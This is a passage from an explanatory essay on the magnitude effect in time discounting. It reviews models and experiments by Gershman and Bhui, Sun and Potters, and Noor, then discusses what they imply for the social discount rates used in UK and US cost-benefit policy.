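3. She can reduce the noise by thinking harder. Gershman and Bhui assume that she takes in more information when the reward r is large and less when it is distant. Under their assumptions, the best noise level is σₑ² = σᵤ²/(β|r|), where β measures how strongly her effort responds to the reward.
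4. Substituting this into the expression for k gives k = 1/(β|r|), so larger rewards lose less of their value with delay.

If β is 0.1 and time is measured in years, k is 1 for $10, 0.1 for $100 and 0.01 for $1,000. With a one-year delay, the three rewards keep 50, 91 and 99 percent of their value.

The model also implies that choices about large rewards should be more consistent, because people have imagined those rewards more precisely. Gershman and Bhui looked for this in the 1,382 answers from the justification study and found that discount rates varied less for large sums and for people who had to justify themselves. But each person gave only one answer, so this is variation between people, and a group with lower rates will often have a narrower spread anyway. Better evidence comes from 1,284 Mexican students who each made 27 choices. Their choices became more consistent as the sums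 grew, and the model fitted these choices better than several standard discounting models did.

Gershman and Bhui then ran their own experiment, in which 221 people in two groups chose between $1 now and a later sum averaging $5. The later sums ranged from $1 to $9 in both groups, but clustered around $5 in one and were spread more evenly in the other. As the model implies, the greater variance weakened the link between reward size and consistent choices but left the magnitude effect unchanged. But this time the best fit was a hyperbolic model in which the influence of size was free to vary.

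The formula's main weakness is that it predicts too large an effect. If k is inversely proportional to the reward, it halves each time the reward doubles, whereas the rates in most of the studies compared earlier fell by 5 to 18 percent. Between $100 and $25,000, k should fall 250-fold, but Green, Myerson and McFadden found a fivefold drop in the six-month rate. The general idea may survive with a weaker link between reward and effort, but the exact link is an assumption. The model also fails for losses. It implies that people should prefer to postpone them, and Gershman and Bhui acknowledge that it cannot explain the reversed magnitude effect that some studies find for losses.

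### The cost of time

Animals that forage for food do best if they maximize the reward they collect per unit of time. *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* derives a magnitude effect from this principle. Suppose an animal can spend time t to obtain a reward r, and between such opportunities it spends an average time T collecting an average reward R elsewhere. Its overall reward rate is (r + R)/(t + T). An immediate reward s is equally good if (s + R)/T equals that rate, which gives

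s/r = (T − R × t/r)/(T + t).

The left side is the fraction of its value that the reward keeps after the delay. It rises with r because the food the animal misses elsewhere is a smaller share of a larger reward. If T and t are both 20 seconds and R is 2 pellets, a reward of 5 pellets keeps 30 percent of its value and a reward of 32 pellets keeps 47 percent.

The pigeons and rats described earlier showed no reliable effect, and Scholten and Read list three further animal studies without one, although animals should provide the clearest support for this account. These results don't refute it, since the predicted effect disappears when there is nothing to collect elsewhere, and it may be small in a laboratory. The account is harder to apply to Thaler's questions, because a person waiting a year for a lottery payment goes on earning and spending as usual, whereas a pigeon waiting for one reward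 cannot look for another.

### Dividing money between two dates

Most experiments make people choose between an earlier payment and a later one, and researchers cannot tell from such choices whether a larger sum changes the discount rate or the curvature of utility. Sun and Potters separated the two by letting 203 students at Tilburg University divide money between two dates four weeks apart. The budgets were €20, €40, €60, €80 and €160, and the return on money left until the later date ranged from zero to 43 percent. One student in ten was paid according to one of their decisions.

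A more patient student puts more money on the later date at every return. The curvature of her utility affects how much she changes the division between the two dates when the return changes. If her utility is nearly proportional to money, she moves the whole budget to whichever date offers more after discounting. If it is strongly curved, she keeps some money on both dates even when the return is high. Researchers can therefore learn about the discount rate from the average division, and about curvature from how much the division changes with the return.

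The estimated discount rate for utility fell from 70 percent a year at €20 to 24 percent at €160. Utility also became closer to proportional to money, as its estimated exponent rose from 0.928 to 0.968, where 1 means no curvature. Sun and Potters calculated that ignoring curvature, as most studies do, would raise the estimated discount rates to 106 percent at €20 and 26 percent at €160, an increase of 36 percentage points at the smallest budget but only 2 at the largest.

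These are averages from a model, and individual students varied. For 37 percent of them, the discount factor rose with the budget more often than it fell. The reverse was true for 15 percent, and 43 percent showed no detectable change. Students divided the money in only 28 percent of all decisions, so many students' choices only loosely constrained their curvature.

The change in curvature supports Holden and Quiggin's proposal. Sun and Potters assumed the same background consumption of €7.89 a day at every budget. If students took more of it into account when the budget was larger, their utility would look less curved, as it did. A model by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine has a similar implication. In it, people spend a small windfall at once because resisting temptation takes effort, but they save part of a large one, and the exact date the savings arrive matters little. An inability to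 borrow could also produce a magnitude effect, but it should have made utility look more curved at larger budgets.

The change cannot come from people's general attitude to risk, because experiments with gambles usually find that curvature increases with the stakes. This casts doubt on the common practice of using choices between lotteries to correct discount rates for curvature, as Andersen and colleagues did in Denmark.

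The fall in the discount rate supports a different set of explanations. Noor's model implies such a fall, and so does a fixed cost of waiting that applies to any postponement. Greater mental effort or attention to the difference in euros could also produce it, and this experiment cannot distinguish between them. The discount rate fell even after Sun and Potters allowed for curvature, so curvature alone cannot explain the fall. They know of no existing theory that accounts for both changes.

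## What the effect means for constant-rate discounting in long-term policy

In cost-benefit analysis, which compares a project's total costs and benefits in money, governments usually discount small and large projects at the same rate. If people's own rates fall as the sums grow, no single rate can represent their preferences about both. Andersen and colleagues agree in principle, writing that a significant magnitude effect would make it wrong to use one rate for projects of every size in such analysis.

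They conclude that the effect they measured in Denmark is "not economically significant for the design of policy for Danes". They see no reason to use different discount rates within the range of sums they tested, which ended at about $600. They leave open whether the result holds for tens or hundreds of thousands of kroner. If it does, they say, one rate would suit policies on small tax refunds, consumer loans and mortgages.

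The delays were also no longer than a year, and a difference in discount rates that hardly matters over one year can matter a great deal over 30. At the mean rates in their conclusion, 11.3 percent for the smaller sum and 7.9 percent for the larger, $100 received in a year is worth $90 or $93 now. If the same rates applied for 30 years, $100 received at the end would be worth $4 or $10 now. The median rates of 4.2 and 3.5 percent, which they prefer, would give $29 and $36.

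It is also unclear how to measure the size of a public project. A cost of £1 billion is about £15 for each person in the United Kingdom. Experiments on how individuals discount $15 and $3,000 do not settle whether the total or each person's share should determine the rate.

### What the effect contradicts

The answers Thaler collected rule out a constant rate applied directly to money. The discounted utility model is harder to refute, because curved utility could make the rates for money vary with the sum. Chapman tested this in 1996 by asking students how large a prize would have to be for the increase from $500 to feel as big as the increase from nothing to $500. When Chapman used their answers to recalculate the one-year rates, they fell to between 5 and 20 percent and differed little between sums. But Chapman noted that such strongly curved utility had pushed all the rates so low that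 differences were hard to detect. Sun and Potters still found a large magnitude effect after allowing for curvature.

Noor (2008) proves in *Decreasing Impatience and the Magnitude Effect Jointly Contradict Exponential Discounting* that constant-rate discounting of utility cannot produce both the magnitude effect and discount rates for money that decline with delay, whatever the shape of the utility function. It can produce either one alone. Suppose the utility of a reward is the logarithm of its amount and the annual discount factor is 0.9. Then $100 loses 37 percent of its present value in the first year of delay, but only 15 percent of what remains in the eleventh, so the rate for money declines. But $1,000 loses 50 percent in the first year, which is the opposite of the magnitude effect.

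If people discount utility at a constant rate, the magnitude effect conflicts with the finding that discount rates decline with delay. Suppose someone values $100 in ten years as much as $20 now. With constant discounting, adding a year to both delays keeps the two equal in value, so she values $100 in eleven years as much as $20 in one year. The magnitude effect means that $20 loses a larger share of its value over a one-year wait than $100 does. The $100 must therefore lose a larger share of its remaining value in the eleventh year of waiting than in the first, but if her discount rate declines with delay, it must lose a smaller share.

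A person who shows both patterns will reverse some of her preferences when both dates move further away. Suppose she values $100 at $70 today if it comes in one year, $30 if it comes in ten years and $28 if it comes in eleven. She takes $80 now over $100 in a year. The magnitude effect implies that $80 keeps at most 30 percent of its value over ten years, so $80 in ten years is worth no more than $24 to her today. She therefore prefers $100 in eleven years, which is worth $28. Fishburn and Rubinstein showed in 1982 that constant-rate discounting does not allow this reversal.

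Noor assumes that people can rank all dated rewards consistently, that their valuations have no sudden jumps, and that they prefer more money to less and earlier money to later. The proof uses no evidence from gambles, so it does not depend on whether the same utility function applies to both risk and delay. But real choices may not meet the assumptions. Read found that people discount more over a period when it is divided into shorter intervals, which is incompatible with a consistent ranking. People may also expect their income to change, which could reverse a preference even if their discount rate for utility is constant.

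The theorem also requires both findings to hold for the same people. In a separate analysis of the Danish data, Andersen and colleagues found no statistical evidence that rates declined with delay. The theorem therefore gives no reason to reject constant-rate discounting of utility for the Danish participants.

### One large payment or many small ones

If governments let the discount rate depend on the size of a benefit, a project's value would depend on how someone divided it up. By the median answers in Thaler's study, $4,000 in a year is worth $3,000 now. The same $4,000 is worth only about $1,000 now if it is counted as separate payments of $60, each worth $15. A programme that costs $2,000 now would therefore pass a cost-benefit test as a single project but fail if it were split into 67 small ones.

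If the discount rate varies with the size of a payment, the total value depends on how the payment is divided. For the total to stay the same however the payment is divided, a tenth of the payment must have a tenth of the value. Value must therefore be proportional to the amount, which means that all amounts due on the same date have the same discount factor. That factor can fall with delay at any pace, so rates that decline with delay also keep the total the same.

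In fairness to Thaler's respondents, they were judging isolated sums and never agreed to have their answers added up. Someone about to receive 66 payments of $60 might refuse to sell a 67th for $15. Noor's theorem covers only single rewards, not combinations of them, and the discounted utility model values all of a year's consumption together. To show a real inconsistency, an experimenter would have to find people who sell the small payments one by one for $1,000 in total and then buy them back as a bundle for $3,000.

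The reply is much weaker as a defence of size-dependent rates in policy. People receive public benefits on top of their income and the benefits of other projects. If $60 is worth more than $15 when it is part of a larger total, an analyst has to consider that total. The total is almost the same whichever small project is under review, so the projects should have the same rate. The exception is a project large enough to noticeably change the total.

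### Delays of several decades

Long-term policy also depends on how the effect changes as delays grow, but there is little evidence on this. The longest delays with usable figures come from the 20 students in the study by Green, Myerson and McFadden. The table shows the rates Andersen and colleagues list for the smallest and largest sums, and what each dollar was worth at those rates with continuous compounding.

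| Delay | Rate for $100 | Rate for $25,000 | Value now per dollar, $100 | Value now per dollar, $25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 75% | 12% | 83 cents | 97 cents |
| 1 year | 39% | 9% | 68 cents | 91 cents |
| 5 years | 18% | 8% | 41 cents | 67 cents |
| 10 years | 10% | 5% | 37 cents | 61 cents |
| 20 years | 8% | 6% | 20 cents | 30 cents |

The larger sum's advantage in present value grows with delay, even though the gap between the discount rates shrinks. Per dollar, the larger sum is worth 17 percent more than the smaller at three months and 49 percent more at twenty years, while the difference in rates falls from 63 percentage points to two. In the study by Benzion and colleagues, the gap between the rates for $40 and $5,000 also shrank, from 27 points at six months to 7 at four years, while the larger sum's advantage in present value grew from 14 to 32 percent.

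The two measures diverge because a yearly rate spreads the whole difference in value over the delay. If a large sum were worth 1.5 times as much per dollar as a small one at every delay, their rates would differ by 41 points at one year, 4.5 points at nine years and 2 points at twenty. Chapman's second experiment used delays of one and nine years, and the one-year rates were about 130 percent for a gain of $500 and 55 percent for gains of $1,500 and $4,500. Andersen and colleagues read the values off a graph and saw no magnitude effect at nine years, but a gap of 4.5 points would be hard to see on a graph that also shows a rate of 130 percent.

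None of this supports an estimate for longer periods. The twenty-year rates are rounded to whole percentages, so the larger sum's advantage could be anywhere between 22 and 82 percent from rounding alone. The uncertainty is far greater over 200 years, because the students' answers don't show whether the rates would stay at 8 and 6 percent. If they did, a dollar from the larger sum would be worth 55 times as much as a dollar from the smaller. If the advantage stopped growing after twenty years, it would be worth 1.5 times as much, and the 200-year rates would differ by only 0.2 percentage points.

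A twenty-year-old can also imagine collecting a prize at forty, but the benefits of a policy in 200 years will all go to other people. These experiments involved rewards that participants would receive themselves, so they do not show whether people would discount large benefits to later generations less steeply than small ones.

### How governments choose a discount rate

A government that wants to predict whether households will wait for a larger tax refund needs to know the discount rates people actually use, including any magnitude effect. But when it decides whether to build a flood barrier, it has to choose how much weight to give to people several decades from now. Thaler's data would be a poor basis for that choice. Even at the lowest one-year median rate, 29 percent for $3,000, a benefit of £1 million in 30 years would be worth only £167 today, compared with £412,000 at 3 percent.

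Respect for citizens' preferences is one reason for a government to use people's own discount rates, but the preferences in these experiments concern private windfalls. They also shift when the wording changes from dollars to percentages, so it is unclear which version the government should respect. Relying on them leaves out the preferences of people who are not yet born.

Li and Pizer (2018), in *The Discount Rate for Public Policy over the Distant Future*, distinguish two ways of setting a social discount rate, the rate a government uses to compare present and future costs and benefits. The prescriptive approach starts from how society ought to value the future, and the descriptive approach starts from the returns that households and firms face.

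The usual prescriptive formula is the Ramsey Rule, which OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* sets out as

r = δ + ηg.

δ is the rate at which society discounts future utility itself, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year and η is 1, the second term adds 2 percentage points to the discount rate, because later recipients will be richer and need the money less. According to the OECD chapter, δ should reflect society's preference between generations, not individuals' impatience.

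The United Kingdom uses a version of this rule and changed its figures in 2026. The old headline rate of 3.5 percent consisted of 0.5 for δ, 2 for growth and 1 for the risk of catastrophe. In their *Green Book Discount Rate Review* for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended lowering expected growth to 1.5 percent, raising η to 1.25 and subtracting half a point because the possibility of rare disasters makes saving more valuable. This gives 0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.875 percent. After comparing the result with bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance, they settled on 2 percent and added one point for the risk of a typical project. On 28 October 2026, HM Treasury updated the discounting guidance in *The Green Book* (2013), the government's manual for assessing public spending, and the headline rate is now 3 percent. According to the University of York (2026), ministers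 accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

The formula does not include the size of the project. Freeman and Groom want the manual to state "only one specific discount rate for any given risk and maturity", where maturity means the delay. They recommend a lower rate of 1.5 percent for projects such as pandemic preparedness, but this is because these projects bring the most benefit when society is doing badly.

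British policy has not used constant-rate discounting for the distant future since 2003. HM Treasury's previous schedule started at 3.5 percent and fell to 3 percent after 30 years and 2.5 percent after 75. Freeman and Groom recommended starting at the Treasury's new rate of 3 percent and lowering it to 2.5 and 2.25 percent at the same points. A benefit of £1 million in 100 years was worth about £51,000 under the previous schedule and would be worth about £78,000 under theirs.

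These rates decline because long-run growth is uncertain, not because of impatience. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1 or 3 percent for the next century. A pound in 100 years is then worth either 37 pence or 5 pence today, and the average of 21 pence corresponds to a rate of about 1.6 percent. Over a single year, the same averaging gives almost exactly 2 percent. As the delay grows, the value at the high rate shrinks faster, so the average depends more on the low rate.

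The United States has mostly taken the descriptive approach. Its 2003 guidance uses 7 percent, the pre-tax return on private investment, and 3 percent, the return consumers receive on their savings. The Biden administration replaced both with 2 percent in 2023, but President Trump reinstated the older guidance, as EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* describes. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* applies 7 percent when adding up the costs and savings of regulations. These rates leave out the magnitude effect, even though it is also part of how people behave, because they come from market returns. A government bond pays the same yield on $1,000 as on $1 million.

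The choice between the two American rates matters far more for climate policy than the Danish magnitude effect would. Li and Pizer report that estimated climate benefits are six to nine times higher at 3 percent than at 7 percent. They argue that the appropriate rate for distant benefits approaches the consumer rate. In their model, a policy that displaces private investment reduces consumption by about 1.5 times its price, but that factor applies only once, so over a century it changes the yearly rate by about 0.4 percentage points.

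### Projects that change economic growth

Very large projects may need different treatment, but for a reason unrelated to the magnitude effect. Analysts who use the Ramsey Rule normally take g from a forecast and assume that the project will not change it. *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects* (Dietz and Hepburn, 2013) examines projects large enough to make that assumption false. Such a project changes people's future wealth, and therefore the discount rate that should apply to its benefits. The solution is to compare total discounted utility with and without the project.

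Suppose a project raises consumption in one year by 10 percent, and utility is logarithmic. Utility rises by ln(1.1), or about 0.095. The conventional method assigns every extra pound the same value as the first and gives 0.100, about 5 percent too much.

The errors can be much larger over long periods. Dietz and Hepburn used a standard model of the climate and the economy to value a 200-year programme to stabilize atmospheric carbon dioxide at 420 parts per million. With δ at 1 percent and η at 0.5, the conventional method undervalued the programme by about $25 trillion, or roughly 30 percent. With η at 1, a common choice, the full calculation showed a net benefit, while the conventional one showed a net loss under two of the three growth paths they tried.

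Their other case is the Nam Theun II hydroelectric dam in Laos. Its net costs during construction reached about $240 million a year, when the country's yearly consumption was around $2.5 billion. For values of η between about 3 and 3.75, which are high but within the range some economists defend, the conventional method could give the wrong answer about whether the dam was worth building.

The magnitude effect would always mean a lower rate for the larger sum. But the error Dietz and Hepburn describe can go in either direction, and depends on a project's size relative to the economy. The Laotian dam would be a small project in Britain, and the difference between $15 and $3,000 is negligible in any economy.

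Freeman and Groom recommend a detailed welfare analysis instead of a standard discount rate for projects that could transform the economy and for effects more than 125 years away. If the Treasury does apply a discount rate to the transformational projects, they see no convincing reason to use different values from those it uses for everything else.
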